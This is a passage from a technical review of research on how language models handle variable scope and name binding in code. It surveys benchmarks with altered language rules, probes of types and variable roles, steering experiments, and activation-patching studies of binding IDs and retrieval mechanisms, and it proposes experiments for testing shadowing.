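| CodeLlama 13B, fine-tuned on the task | 74% | 25% |

GPT-4o mini's Java score rose to more than eight times its original value when the model was shown one example, so much of the difficulty seems to lie in reproducing Joern's output. One printed case supports this reading. A C function receives `lock` and eventually passes `lock->lock` to another function. Joern's path between the two goes through a check, `ASSERT_VALID_LOCK(lock)`, which a programmer could reasonably leave out because its name suggests that it only inspects the lock. Other mistakes were real errors. For example, the fine-tuned CodeLlama linked `if(lock->owner != me)` to `return`, which describes the order in which statements run, not where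 a value goes. Even after fine-tuning, it got the whole graph right for only 20% of the Java functions. Su and McMillan used simple prompts and didn't test models trained to reason, so the benchmark by Xie and colleagues is better evidence of what reasoning models can do.

### Putting the rules in the prompt

To find out whether a model follows a language's rules or goes by what programs usually do, one can supply the rules and then change them. Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, did this with C\*, a very small language that looks like C. Their rule for reading a variable is

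$$\frac{\sigma(x) = v}{\langle x, \sigma \rangle \rightarrow v}$$

where $\sigma$ is a table of variables and their current values. If the table pairs $x$ with $v$, then $x$ evaluates to $v$.

They altered the operators in two ways. In one version, familiar symbols exchange meanings, so that `+` subtracts and `-` adds. In the other, characters from the ancient Caucasian Albanian script replace the operators and keywords. Models had to predict the final value of every variable. These are the percentages of correct answers on 162 programs that people had written, typically about 19 lines long:

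| Model | No rules given | Standard rules | Exchanged operators | Unfamiliar symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 31 | 26 | 6 | 8 |
| GPT-4o mini, reasoning in writing | 68 | 78 | 2 | 38 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32 | 29 | 4 | 12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, reasoning in writing | 75 | 75 | 3 | 56 |
| o3-mini | 94 | 100 | 41 | 84 |
| GPT-5-mini | 100 | 99 | 79 | 94 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93 | 100 | 97 | 94 |

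Most models did worse with exchanged operators than with symbols that had no familiar meaning, so the usual meaning of `+` was interfering. Most also matched individual rules to descriptions almost perfectly, so they could generally read the notation. Their scores still depended on how the rules were written. QwQ 32B, another reasoning model, scored 71% with exchanged operators under the rules used for the table, but only 7% under a version that split each computation into smaller steps.

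Gemini 2.5 Pro is an exception to the claim in the paper's title, at least on short programs. But on machine-generated programs with a median length of 794 lines, its score fell from 69% under standard rules to 26% with exchanged operators.

The altered rules concern operators and keywords. C\* keeps one table of names for the whole program, so it has no shadowing, and these scores say nothing directly about scope. But the method would suit scope very well, because a tester could leave the program alone and change only the scope rule:

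```python
x = 1

def g():
    return x

def f():
    x = 2
    return g()

y = f()
```

In Python `y` is 1, because the search for `x` goes from `g` to the module where the program defines `g`. Under dynamic scope, which early versions of Lisp used, the search goes from a function to its caller, so it would find the `x` in `f` and `y` would be 2. A model that always guessed the first assignment, or always the latest, would give the same answer under both rules, as would a model using any other strategy that ignores the prompt's description of the language. Thimmaiah and colleagues did not run this test.

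### Programs that use an undeclared name

Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*, used the same language but asked the model for a much shorter answer, namely whether a program is valid and, if it isn't, which rule it breaks. They made five faulty versions of each of 491 valid programs, giving 2,946 programs including the originals. One kind of fault is an undeclared variable. In the paper's example, `ans = (a + b)` becomes `ans = (y + b)`, and the program never declares `y`.

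Small open models did well on short programs when they reasoned in writing. Under standard rules, written reasoning raised Qwen2.5-Coder 32B's score from 70% to 99% and Ministral 3 14B's from 90% to 99%. On machine-generated programs with a median length of 786 lines, the two models scored 73% and 88%. Undeclared variables were among the faults they most often missed in these longer programs, perhaps because they have to compare a name with declarations hundreds of lines away.

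A model can find this fault without knowing anything about scope. In the printed example, `y` appears nowhere else, so it is enough to search for another occurrence of the same token. Testing scope would require a name that the program does declare, in a place the use can't reach:

```js
if (true) {
  let y = 1;
}
var ans = y;
```

This JavaScript program stops with an error because `y` exists only inside the braces. With `var y = 1`, it runs and sets `ans` to 1. Token matching finds a declaration of `y` in both versions.

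None of these results isolates shadowing, closures, or declarations with `global` and `nonlocal` (Python's keyword for reassigning a variable of an enclosing function), in models released in 2026 or earlier. The nearest evidence from 2026 includes *An Execution-Verified Multi-Language Benchmark for Code Semantic Reasoning*, which tests ten models on predicting which functions a program calls. A recurring mistake was to choose the function by a variable's declared type when the call depends on the type of the object it holds at runtime. If a variable of type `Animal` holds a `Dog`, and both types define `speak`, the model has to choose between two definitions with the same name, but the answer depends on the object's type rather than on scope.

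*Can LLMs Reason About Runtime Behavior?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 correctly answered 37.71% of questions about how code in twelve repositories behaves when it runs. The median question involved 603 function calls in 7 files. Answering these questions must involve resolving names, but a wrong answer could come from losing track of almost any part of the execution.

### Written reasoning and running the code

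In all these tests, a model can get the answer without resolving the name internally. It might work through the code in written steps or, if it has the tools, run the program and read the value. In either case, a correct answer would be weak evidence of what the model's activations represent.

The objection is only partly right for written reasoning. A model could write out tables such as "module: x = 1" and "f: x = 2", as students do with Jain and Choppella's paper machine. The final lookup would then be easy, because the model would only have to match tokens in the right table. Writing breaks the problem into smaller decisions and stores the results in the text, but the model still has to decide which table each assignment changes and which table to search. If it writes that line 5 changes the module's `x`, it has already answered the scope question, correctly or not.

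The results with altered rules fit this account. With written reasoning, GPT-4o mini's score rose from 26% to 78% under standard rules but fell from 6% to 2% with exchanged operators. The extra steps helped it carry out a computation, but with exchanged operators it apparently carried out the wrong one. A model that treats Python's `if` as creating a new scope could likewise reason carefully to the wrong value of `y`. Written reasoning did help with exchanged operators in the validity test, where Qwen2.5-Coder 14B's score rose from 41% to 74%. This doesn't contradict the account, because most of the faults in that test, such as a `break` outside a loop, don't depend on what the exchanged operators mean.

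As with the swapped built-in functions, training a model to reason seems to help more than prompting it to. In Xie and colleagues' results, every model trained to reason beat every other model on all three measures of data dependency. When Su and McMillan added "Let's think step by step" to their prompt, Gemini's share of correct links rose from 10.3% to 14.3% in Java but fell from 1.8% to 1.2% in C/C++. GPT-4o mini's share fell slightly in both. *Evaluating Code Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models Under Real-World Settings* (Liu, Ghazanfari and colleagues, 2025) found that models with high reasoning effort were consistently better at predicting what Python code does. The ten models tested still did 36.16% worse on average at predicting outputs when the code was complex.

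A model can also make mistakes in intermediate steps and still give the correct final value. *CoRE* (2026), a different benchmark from the similarly named one by Xie and colleagues, includes questions about those steps. It reports "superficial execution" in leading models, in which they use shortcuts instead of following the code. A scope test should therefore score the model's stated choice of variable as well as the value.

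With code execution, the objection is much stronger. A model that runs any of the six programs above will report the right `y` even if it has learned nothing about scope. None of these studies scored models that could run the code. Running the program is the better method for someone who only needs the value, but it is less help in finding which variable a name refers to. Two programs in the middle row of the table both give 1. To tell them apart, the model would have to add a line that prints `x` after a call to `f`, or use a tool that analyses scope. A single run also covers only one path through the code, but a programmer who wants to change a variable needs to know about every use.

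The six programs are short enough that a current reasoning model could probably solve them by writing out its steps. A more informative experiment would test each model on the same programs with an immediate answer and no written steps, with written reasoning, and with access to an interpreter. Only the immediate answer requires the model to choose between the definitions before it writes anything. If a model solved all six that way, including versions with the definition of `f` moved and the numbers exchanged, it would have to combine information about scope, calls and assignments in its activations before it answered.

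## Reading variable information from a model's activations

A probe can test whether a model's activations contain the information needed to tell which of two definitions a name refers to. A scope probe would take the activations at two occurrences of the same identifier and predict whether both refer to the same variable. Published probes of code models predict other properties, such as a program's syntax, a variable's type or how its value changes, but their results still show what a scope probe would have to control for.

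### Designing a probe for scope

The programs with `global x` and `global z` make a good starting pair. The `x` on line 5 and the `x` in the last line are the same variable only with `global x`, while their spelling, their indentation and the distance between them stay the same. A full experiment needs many such programs:

1. Collect pairs of occurrences that share a name, and label each pair "same variable" or "different variables". If the different variables also had different names, the probe could succeed by comparing spellings.
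2. Read the vectors at tokens that come after everything that determines the answer. For `x = 2` below a `global` line, the `x` itself will do. If a function prints `x` before assigning to it, the probe has to read a later token, such as the last one in the function.
3. Train a separate probe on each layer. Choose the best layer on one set of programs and report accuracy on another.
4. Balance the two labels for distance, indentation and the number of assignments in between. Then train a second classifier on those properties alone, which the probe has to beat.
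5. Test on names and scope rules that the probe never saw in training. For example, train on Python's `global` and test on `let` and `var` in JavaScript.

Some further checks are cheap. At the embedding layer, before any attention, every `x` has the same vector. In most current models the vector doesn't even contain the token's position, because, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, explain, these models add position inside the attention mechanism. If a probe beats chance at this layer, the names themselves must predict the labels, perhaps because programs reuse `i` for different variables more often than `config`. A program can also contain `global x` in the wrong function:

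```python
x = 1

def g():
    global x
    x = 3

def f():
    x = 2
    return x
```

The `x` in `f` is local here, so a probe that only detects the text `global x` would get it wrong.

A probe can also fail because of its form, even when the activations contain the information. Most probes are linear, which means that they multiply each entry of a vector by a learned weight and add up the results. Suppose the vectors $a$ and $b$ at the two occurrences each encode whether the variable is local (L) or module-level (M). If a linear probe reads the two vectors joined end to end, its score has the form $s(a) + t(b)$. In programs with one variable of each kind, the occurrences refer to the same variable when $a$ and $b$ match, so the score should be high in those cases. Then $s(L) + t(L)$ and $s(M) + t(M)$ must both be above the cutoff, while $s(L) + t(M)$ and $s(M) + t(L)$ must both be below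 it. This is impossible because the two pairs of scores have the same total. A probe of the form $a^\top W b$, with a learned matrix $W$, can compare the vectors.

### Spelling, distance and syntax in earlier probes

Anand, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Study of What Code-LLMs (Do Not) Learn*, joined vectors in this way to test whether a value flows from one identifier to another. They clustered the joined vectors and used the clusters to classify new pairs. There were usually more clusters than labels, so the researchers concluded that models encode such links non-linearly. But joining two vectors could alone produce extra clusters, even if each vector encodes its variable simply.

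Their method recognised 84–94% of the pairs with a link but only 57–71% of the pairs without one. The second figure matters more for shadowing, because a variable's use and a definition shadowed at that point have the same name but no link. Their "no link" label also covers pairs with different names, so the second figure doesn't measure shadowing directly.

Anand and colleagues also showed why researchers need to control for the distance between tokens. Earlier researchers had scored attention heads by how often each head's strong attention matched a syntactic relation. The heads that scored best often just attended to the next token. They scored well because neighbouring tokens in code nearly always have a syntactic relation.

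*What does Transformer learn about source code?* (Zhang, Li and Jin, 2022) has a similar problem with spelling. It extracts links between tokens from the attention of CodeBERT, a small model of code, and finds some between definitions and uses. In 1,000 samples, it also finds 1,826 links between one `self` and another, and treats these as closely related to data flow. In Python, `self` is the usual name for a method's first parameter, so the `self` in one method is a different variable from the `self` in another. An attention head that matches identical tokens would produce the same links whether or not the tokens referred to the same variable.

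Even with these controls, a successful probe wouldn't show that the model uses the information. The probe might compute part of the answer itself. For example, the vector at line 5 might record only that the name after `global` was `x`, and the probe could learn that this means "module-level" even if the model never does. Later layers might also use the latest assignment instead of the information the probe reads.

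Running the same probe on a model with random weights shows how well the probe can do without anything the model learned. In *AST-Probe*, Hernández López, Weyssow and colleagues (2022) included this control when they used activations to reconstruct programs' syntax trees, which show how the parts of a program nest inside one another. For Python, the best model's trees had an F1 score of 0.75, compared with 0.37 for a model with random layers. RoBERTa, a model trained on ordinary English text, reached 0.68, so much of this success didn't depend on training on code. All the models did best in their middle layers.

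A syntax tree shows which function an `x` is in, which is needed to resolve its scope. But the `global x` and `global z` programs have trees of the same shape, so a model could encode that shape perfectly without encoding which variable line 5 changes.

### Attention from a variable's name to its type

A variable's type is the kind of value it holds, such as a whole number or a string of text. North, Atapour-Abarghouei and Bencomo (2025), in *Beyond Syntax*, looked for attention heads that connect a variable's name to its type in three older models, Llama 2 7B, GPT-J 6B and Pythia 2.8B. They generated programs in Python, Java and Go, and kept a head only if its strongest attention from a variable's name went to that variable's type in every example.

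Each model had such heads. One head in Pythia picked the right type for each of three variables in both Java, which puts the type before the name (`int x`), and Go, which puts it after (`var x int`). Attention only reaches backwards, so in Go the head must connect a later occurrence of the name to the declaration.

North and colleagues then trained small neural networks, called probes, to predict a variable's type from the residual stream at its name. They trained one probe per language and tested each on all three languages. Accuracy on languages a probe hadn't seen was at least 95% in Llama 2 and GPT-J, and ranged from 72% to 99% in Pythia. The probes could hardly have relied on where a language puts the type, so these models seem to represent types similarly across languages.

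To find out whether the heads supply this information, North and colleagues set the heads' output to zero and ran the same probes again. In its own language, every probe had been 100% accurate before. These are the scores afterwards:

| Language | Llama 2 7B | GPT-J 6B | Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 55% | 30% | 44% |
| Java | 85% | 95% | 98% |
| Go | 40% | 85% | 91% |

Accuracy fell to between 20% and 75% on the other languages. North and colleagues write that the Java and Go probes could still detect types in their own language, perhaps from clues in its syntax. That is true of five of the six probes, but the accuracy of Llama 2's Go probe fell to 40%.

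The heads may have supplied the missing information. But switching them off also produces vectors unlike those the probes were trained on, which could lower accuracy by itself. Training new probes on the altered models would help to separate the two explanations. North and colleagues scored the altered models only with probes, so their results don't show that a model needs these heads to give correct answers. Testing the altered models on code would help to check this.

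In their abstract, they say that they focus on variable declaration and function scope. However, they report results only for variable types and leave function scope to future work. The variables in their printed samples are named `x`, `y` and `z`, so matching names is enough to find the right declaration. Their method could test scope if two variables of different types shared a name, as in this part of a Java program:

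```java
static int x = 1;

static void f() {
    String x = "a";
    System.out.println(x);
}

static void g() {
    System.out.println(x);
}
```

`f` prints a string `x`, while `g` prints the integer `x` from the first line, because the search for its definition never enters `f`. A head that attends to `String` from the first `println` and to `int` from the second would be following scope. A head that always attends to the first declaration, or always to the latest, would attend to the wrong one for one of the two `println` calls.

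### Probing for what a variable does

*Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* (Vasson, Ognev and colleagues, 2026) probes for a variable's role, which describes how its value changes as the program runs. It uses eleven roles from research on the psychology of programming. In the function `total`, which adds up prices, `result` is a "gatherer" because it accumulates values, and `price` is a "walker" because it moves through a collection. Other roles include the "stepper", which counts through a predictable sequence, and the "most-wanted holder", which keeps the best value so far.

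Researchers wrote rules that assign roles to variables automatically and applied them to 126,926 files in five languages. In a sample of 660 variables that a person also labelled, 85.5% of the roles the rules assigned matched the person's, and the rules found 67.8% of the roles the person had marked.

The linear probes read the residual streams of five open models with 2 to 12 billion parameters. For each variable with a role, Vasson and colleagues chose a similar variable without that role, declared in the same way and in the same language. They measured AUROC, the probability that the probe gives a random variable with the role a higher score than a random variable without it, which is 0.5 for guessing. On 4,238 pairs, the probes' average AUROC was between 0.906 and 0.913 for each of the five models.

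The variables' names explain little of this. When Vasson and colleagues gave both variables in a pair neutral names, AUROC fell by only 0.6 to 1.7 percentage points. On the same pairs, the AUROC of a classifier given only the variable's name fell from 0.602 to 0.492, about chance. However, they left other identifiers and comments unchanged, and these may have contained clues.

A harder test used code edited so that a variable lost its role. For example, replacing `total += result` with `total = result` stops `total` from accumulating anything. Across 1,698 pairs of original and edited code, the probes scored the original higher 81.3–87.7% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 75.0% for a classifier given only the code's text. But with a cutoff fixed beforehand, the probes still classified 68–71% of the edited variables as having the role they had lost.

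A probe can score an original program above its edited version and still misclassify the edited version, because ranking a pair requires only a difference in score. For example, the original might score 0.9 and the edited version 0.8 when the cutoff is 0.5. The surrounding code, which the edit leaves mostly unchanged, may keep the score high. A scope probe could similarly give a shadowed variable a slightly lower score but still classify the two occurrences as the same variable, which would make it a poor monitor for a coding agent. Tests should therefore include classifying individual programs.

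The choice of token also had a large effect. Vasson and colleagues trained separate probes at three positions and tested them on the edited pairs:

| Where the probe reads | Original scored higher |
|---|---|
| The variable's name in the original statement | 49.5–59.4% |
| The end of the statement | 79.0–91.5% |
| A use of the variable inserted after the statement | 85.6–92.0% |

At the original name, the probes were close to chance. In `total += result`, the name comes before the operator that the edit changes. The original and edited programs are identical up to that name, and so are the model's vectors, because information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones. The probe therefore gives both versions the same score, which Vasson and colleagues count as half right. The probes did better at the end of the statement, where the model has processed the whole assignment. They did slightly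 better still at an inserted use, such as `print(total)`, but inserting it changes the input and may cause the model to gather information there that would otherwise have stayed elsewhere.

Variables in different scopes can have the same role. In the `global z` program, the module-level `x` and the local `x` both keep their first value, so both have the role "fixed value". A probe could label both roles correctly without distinguishing between the two variables.

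### Steering and correctness

Vasson and colleagues also intervened on the activations while models wrote short Python programs. For most of these experiments they used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into many separate features, and chose the features that best predicted each role. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the residual stream. Adding a direction should encourage the model to use a variable in that role, and removing it should stop the model from doing so.

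Removing a feature often made the role disappear, but few of the resulting programs passed their tests. Each case in the table pairs one feature with one programming task where the model had originally used the role.

| Model | Cases | Role disappeared | Role disappeared, tests passed | Tests passed before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 91 | 41 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 109 | 72 | 4 | 3 |
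| Gemma 3 12B | 187 | 131 | 15 | 13 |

The last column counts only cases where the role also disappeared. The numbers are low partly because the models were weak, solving 33, 14 and 67 of the 121 tasks before any intervention. Removing random features is a fairer comparison. Removing a role's feature produced a working program without the role only 1.3 to 3.7 percentage points more often than removing random features did, a difference that could be chance.

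Adding a direction had weak effects. In Gemma 2 2B, it introduced the missing role in only 10–19% of cases for five representative features. A smaller experiment also tried the probes' own directions. Vasson and colleagues used practice tasks to choose the intervention strength, excluding any that reduced correctness too much. In ten of eleven combinations of model and role, the best choice was not to intervene.

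Information that a probe can read easily may be of little use for controlling what a model writes. The model may not rely on the direction that the probe reads, or it may use that direction for many things, so that changing it breaks the rest of the program.

### Two variables with the same name

None of these experiments tests whether a model distinguishes two variables with the same name, and a non-exhaustive literature search found no probes or interventions that do. The closest studies, such as the one by Wu and colleagues, concern retrieval. *Discovering Variable Binding Circuitry with Desiderata* (2023) likewise uses "variable binding" to mean associating a variable with a specific value.

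*A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues, 2026) is an intervention study of misleading names, and its design would suit the study of scope. It uses 45 sets of three short Python programs. In each set, one program is consistent and two have a conflict between what the function's name or comment suggests and what its code does. For example, one change replaces "even" with "odd" in the description of code that checks for even numbers. Each change keeps the number of tokens the same.

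Four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters predicted what the programs would output. Conflicts lowered their accuracy by 39.7 percentage points on average. That figure overstates how easily names and comments mislead models in general, because Abdelsalam and colleagues kept only conflicts that had misled at least one of the four models.

They then traced the effect by patching the residual stream between paired programs, one token and layer at a time, and measured how far the model's preference moved towards the other program's answer. A score of 0 means the preference didn't move, and 1 means it moved all the way.

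| Token | Layer with the largest effect (median) | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Changed words | about 2 | 1.01 |
| Tokens in between | about 10–11 | 0.52 |
| Last token | about 23–26 | 1.00 |

The scores near 1 are almost guaranteed, because copying the activations of the changed words in an early layer is nearly the same as swapping the prompts, and copying those of the last token in a late layer is nearly the same as copying the answer. The tokens in between are more informative, but Abdelsalam and colleagues included only those that scored at least 0.3, and the typical run had just one. In the example with "even" and "odd", the effect of the changed word passed through the `0` in the code's test for even numbers.

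The `global x` and `global z` programs would suit this method because they differ in one token, and `y` is 2 in the first and 1 in the second. One could copy the vector at the `x` on line 5, in a middle layer, from the `global x` run to the `global z` run. If the model's answer changes from 1 to 2, that vector carried information about which variable the assignment changes. As a control, the same copy should leave the answer at 1 when the program never calls `f`. If the answer changes to 2 there as well, the patch probably only makes the model more likely to answer 2. One could also replace only the part of the vector that a scope probe reads. If this changes the answer in the program that calls `f` but not in the control, the model uses the information that the probe found.

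## Changing activations to find how names are paired with values

Researchers have used patching and related interventions to study how a model finds the value paired with a name. Most of these experiments give each name a single value, so they test retrieval rather than scope. They still matter for scope because a model that has identified the right `x` must then retrieve its value, and how it does this limits how it could distinguish two variables named `x`.

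### A shared tag for each pair

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, gave models short passages about people and places. In one passage, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, and the model has to name Bob's city. The pairing is specific to the passage, so the model can't have learned it in training and must represent it in its activations. Feng and Steinhardt proposed that the model gives each pair a tag, which they call a binding ID:

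1. The vectors at "Alice" and "France" both receive tag 0, and the vectors at "Bob" and "Thailand" both receive tag 1.
2. When a question mentions Bob, the model finds Bob's tag, which is 1.
3. It looks for the country with tag 1, finds Thailand, and answers "Bangkok".

They call the person an entity and the country an attribute. They write $\Gamma_E(e, k)$ for the vector at entity $e$ in pair $k$, and $\Gamma_A(a, k)$ for the vector at attribute $a$ in pair $k$. The shared index $k$ is the only link between the two.

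The same account would apply to a program with two assignments:

```python
a = 5
b = 7
```

The vectors at `a` and 5 would have tag 0, and those at `b` and 7 would have tag 1. To answer a question about `b`, the model would retrieve the value with the same tag, 7. Feng and Steinhardt ran their experiments on English passages, so the program here only illustrates the idea.

### Replacing and moving the vectors

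If the account is right, each vector carries its own word and tag and nothing else that affects the answer. Feng and Steinhardt call this factorizability. To test it on LLaMA 30B, they replaced the vectors at one country, in every layer, with the vectors at the country in the same place in another passage. They kept the vectors at the other words fixed, so the change could not spread through them.

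Suppose the other passage begins with someone who lives in the capital of Italy. The replacement carries "Italy" and tag 0, so the model should answer that Alice lives in Rome and Bob still lives in Bangkok. The results followed this pattern. When the researchers replaced both the name and the country, the model answered correctly about the new name but gave all the candidates roughly equal probability when asked about the old name. In the program, replacing the vectors at the 5 with those at the 8 in `c = 8` should make the model answer 8 for `a` and still answer 7 for `b`.

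The account also predicts that how the model pairs the vectors doesn't depend on where they are, which Feng and Steinhardt call position independence. The models they studied add position inside the attention mechanism, using rotary position embedding (RoPE), so an experimenter can change a vector's apparent position in the text. Feng and Steinhardt gradually shifted the apparent positions of the two names until they had swapped. If the model paired names with countries by position, the answers would have switched, but they hardly changed.

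Moving a country later in the text made it a slightly more likely answer, whichever name the question mentioned. Feng and Steinhardt treated this as a general bias towards recent words. They subtracted each answer's median log probability to correct for it when measuring accuracy.

### Exchanging two tags

A more direct experiment changes the tags and leaves the words alone. It assumes that the model simply adds a tag vector to its representation of a word:

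$$\Gamma_E(e,k) = f_E(e) + b_E(k), \qquad \Gamma_A(a,k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k).$$

Here $f$ represents the word and $b$ the tag. One can't read $b$ off the activations directly, but one can estimate the difference between two tags. Feng and Steinhardt averaged the vectors at the second country over 500 samples and subtracted the average at the first. The countries varied from sample to sample, so their effects cancelled out and left

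$$\Delta_A(1) = b_A(1) - b_A(0).$$

In the program, adding this difference to the vector at 5 gives

$$\Gamma_A(5,0) + \Delta_A(1) = f_A(5) + b_A(1) = \Gamma_A(5,1),$$

so 5 now has the same tag as `b`. Subtracting the difference from the vector at 7 gives 7 the same tag as `a`. The model should then answer 7 for `a` and 5 for `b`, although the text still has them the other way round. Exchanging the tags of the two names as well should restore the original answers.

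The table shows how often LLaMA 30B gave the answer that matched the text.

| Question about | No change | Countries' tags exchanged | Names' tags exchanged | Both exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 99% | 0% | 0% | 97% |
| Second person | 100% | 3% | 1% | 99% |

After the first exchange, the model gave the other person's city almost every time. If the intervention had merely damaged the model, it would have guessed and scored about 50%. The second exchange undid the first. Adding random vectors of the same length left accuracy at 97% or higher.

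The model also used the altered pairs in further reasoning. In a harder task, the question lists several cities and the favourite colour of the person living in each, and the model must give a named person's colour. LLaMA 65B gave the original answer 73–79% of the time before any change, 24–28% after one exchange and 71–77% after both.

### How widely the tags apply

Feng and Steinhardt found binding IDs in every sufficiently large model they tested from the LLaMA and Pythia families, and the exchanges worked better in larger models. The IDs also carried over between tasks. In passages with three people, the researchers removed the IDs, which reduced accuracy to about chance (33%), and then added differences between IDs estimated on another task.

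| Source of the tag differences | Accuracy on capitals |
|---|---|
| The capitals task itself | 88% |
| Capitals, with all the names listed before the countries | 87% |
| People and their favourite foods | 80% |
| Coloured shapes | 71% |
| People and their biographies | 47% |
| Random directions | 31% |

Since tags from sentences about food work in sentences about capitals, they may well work in assignments too, but this remains to be shown.

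Models also use methods other than binding IDs. In a multiple-choice task, Tulu 13B, a fine-tuned LLaMA model, seemed to store an option's letter directly in the vectors at the end of the option's text. In code, the equivalent would be a vector at `b` that contains the 7 itself.

The effect of an intervention also depends on which part of the activations it changes. *A Bag of Concepts?* (2026) intervened on a "verbalizable workspace", a part of the activations that accounts for only 6–7% of their variance but largely determines the outcome when researchers swap one concept for another. Interventions there did not change which concept filled which role. A tool that reads only this workspace might therefore detect that a program involves `a`, `b`, 5 and 7, but not which value belongs to which name.

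### Order of mention

Feng and Steinhardt numbered the tags 0 and 1 for convenience, but the numbers turned out to match an order that the model represents. In *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) studied lists that put seven objects in seven boxes. They took the vector at the box's letter in the question and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In the middle layers of Llama 2 7B, the vectors lined up along one direction in the order the boxes were mentioned.

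Dai and colleagues then moved a vector along this direction. In one list, the coffee is in Box Z, followed by a stone, a map, a coat, a string, a watch and some meat in other boxes. These are the model's answers when asked what Box Z contains:

| Steps along the direction | Answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | coffee |
| 1 | stone |
| 2 | map |
| 3 | map |
| 4 | string |
| 5 | watch |
| 6 | meat |

Each position in the order covers a range along the direction, so a step of fixed size can stay within one range or jump over another. The model repeats the map because one step stays within the map's range, and it skips the coat because another step jumps over the coat's range.

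This is compatible with position independence, because order of mention is different from position in the text. Dai and colleagues put filler words in front of the list, which shifted every token position but kept the boxes in the same order. The value along the direction tracked the order closely and barely correlated with token position. The vector at a name therefore seems to contain a record such as "second box mentioned", which stays with the vector when an experimenter moves it.

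The direction encoded order even when nothing was in a box. When a passage mentioned an apple and Box E separately, the correlation in order between the two was nearly the same as when the apple was in the box. The tag therefore mostly reflects when something appeared and carries little information about whether two things belong together.

Dai and colleagues found the same direction in Llama 3 8B, Qwen1.5, Pythia and Float-7B, a model fine-tuned on code. They tested Float-7B on the English lists, so the result is not evidence of how the model represents a program.

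### Position, name or pointer

Order works well as a tag when the list is short. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, used lists of up to 20 groups and found that models combine three ways of retrieving an answer:

- **Positional:** the model stores the place of the relevant group in the list, such as "second", and takes the answer from that group.
- **Lexical:** the model stores the name in the question, such as "Ann", and takes the answer from the group that contains this name.
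- **Reflexive:** the model stores a pointer to the answer itself and follows it to the place where the answer occurs.

The reflexive mechanism is useful because tokens can't attend to later tokens. In "Tim loves tea", the vector at "Tim" can't contain anything about tea, so the model can't answer "Who loves tea?" by searching for a name whose vector contains "tea". However, the vector at "tea" can hold a pointer back to Tim, which the model can retrieve when the question mentions tea.

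All three mechanisms normally lead to the same answer. To separate them, Gur-Arieh and colleagues constructed pairs of prompts like these:

| | First pair | Second pair | Third pair | Fourth pair | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ann, ale | Joe, jam | Pete, pie | Tim, tea | What does Tim love? |
| Altered | Joe, ale | Ann, pie | Pete, jam | Tim, tea | What does Ann love? |

They ran the model on the altered prompt and copied the vector at its last token into the run on the original prompt. They did this at the last layer before the model retrieves the answer, so the vector should contain the instructions for finding it. Each mechanism then predicts a different answer:

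| What the copied vector tells the model to find | Answer |
|---|---|
| The second pair | jam |
| The pair with Ann | ale |
| Pie | pie |
| Nothing that affects the answer | tea |

A further test checked whether the last layer before retrieval contained a pointer to the answer or the answer itself. The researchers changed "pie" in the altered prompt to "cod", a word that the original prompt did not contain. If the copied vector already held the answer, the model would say "cod". It did not do so until they copied the vector one layer later.

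In Gemma 2 2B, with 20 groups, the positional mechanism controlled the answer at the beginning and end of the list but accounted for only about 20% of answers in the middle. Many other answers came from groups near the position that the copied vector indicated, as if the positional signal were imprecise. Consistent with this, probes easily distinguished the vectors for the first and last groups, but those for the middle groups overlapped. The lexical mechanism contributed most when the answer was the last item in its group, and the reflexive mechanism when it was the first. In an assignment such as `b = 7`, the value comes after the name, which suggests that lexical retrieval would be important.

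The pattern held in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested all nine models on two tasks, and two of the models on all ten tasks.

They also combined the mechanisms in a formula that predicts a score for each group $i$:

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}(i \mid i_P, \sigma(i_P)^2) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_R\}.$$

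The positional term is a bell curve centred on the indicated position $i_P$, and the curve is wider when $i_P$ is in the middle of the list. The lexical term raises only the score of group $i_L$, and the reflexive term only that of group $i_R$. The table shows how closely different versions of the formula matched Gemma 2 2B's probabilities after patching, in a task about musicians, genres and instruments. A value of 1 would be a perfect match.

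| Version | Answer first in its group | Answer in the middle | Answer last |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Without positional | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Without lexical | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without reflexive | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Exact position only | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Equal probability for every group | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

Exact position alone, which earlier work had treated as the whole explanation, predicted the model's answers less well than assuming that every group was equally likely. However, these prompts make the mechanisms point to different groups. When the positional mechanism pointed to the same group as the lexical or reflexive one, the model consistently gave that group's answer.

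When Gur-Arieh and colleagues put filler sentences between the groups, the lexical mechanism weakened. With 10,000 tokens of filler, the positional signal almost disappeared in the first half of the list, except for the first group. For the same reasons, a model could have trouble retrieving a definition hundreds of lines above its use in a long file.

### Models that rely more on names

How much a model relies on each mechanism depends on its design. In *Shifting Mechanisms*, Enouen and Galhotra (2026) ran the same patching test on 22 models. The positional mechanism explained the most answers in all thirteen models that apply RoPE the same way in every layer. In all nine models that vary how they encode position from layer to layer, as many recent models do, either the lexical or the reflexive mechanism explained the most. Of the answers that one of the three mechanisms explained, the positional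 one accounted for 65% in Qwen2.5 72B and 22% in Gemma 4 2B.

These models differ in many other ways, so Enouen and Galhotra also compared small models that differed only in their attention layers. When the layers that can attend to the whole text had no position encoding, a probe identified an item's place in a list of 20 with 82.7% accuracy, down from 94.8%. A probe for the object paired with the item stayed about 99% accurate.

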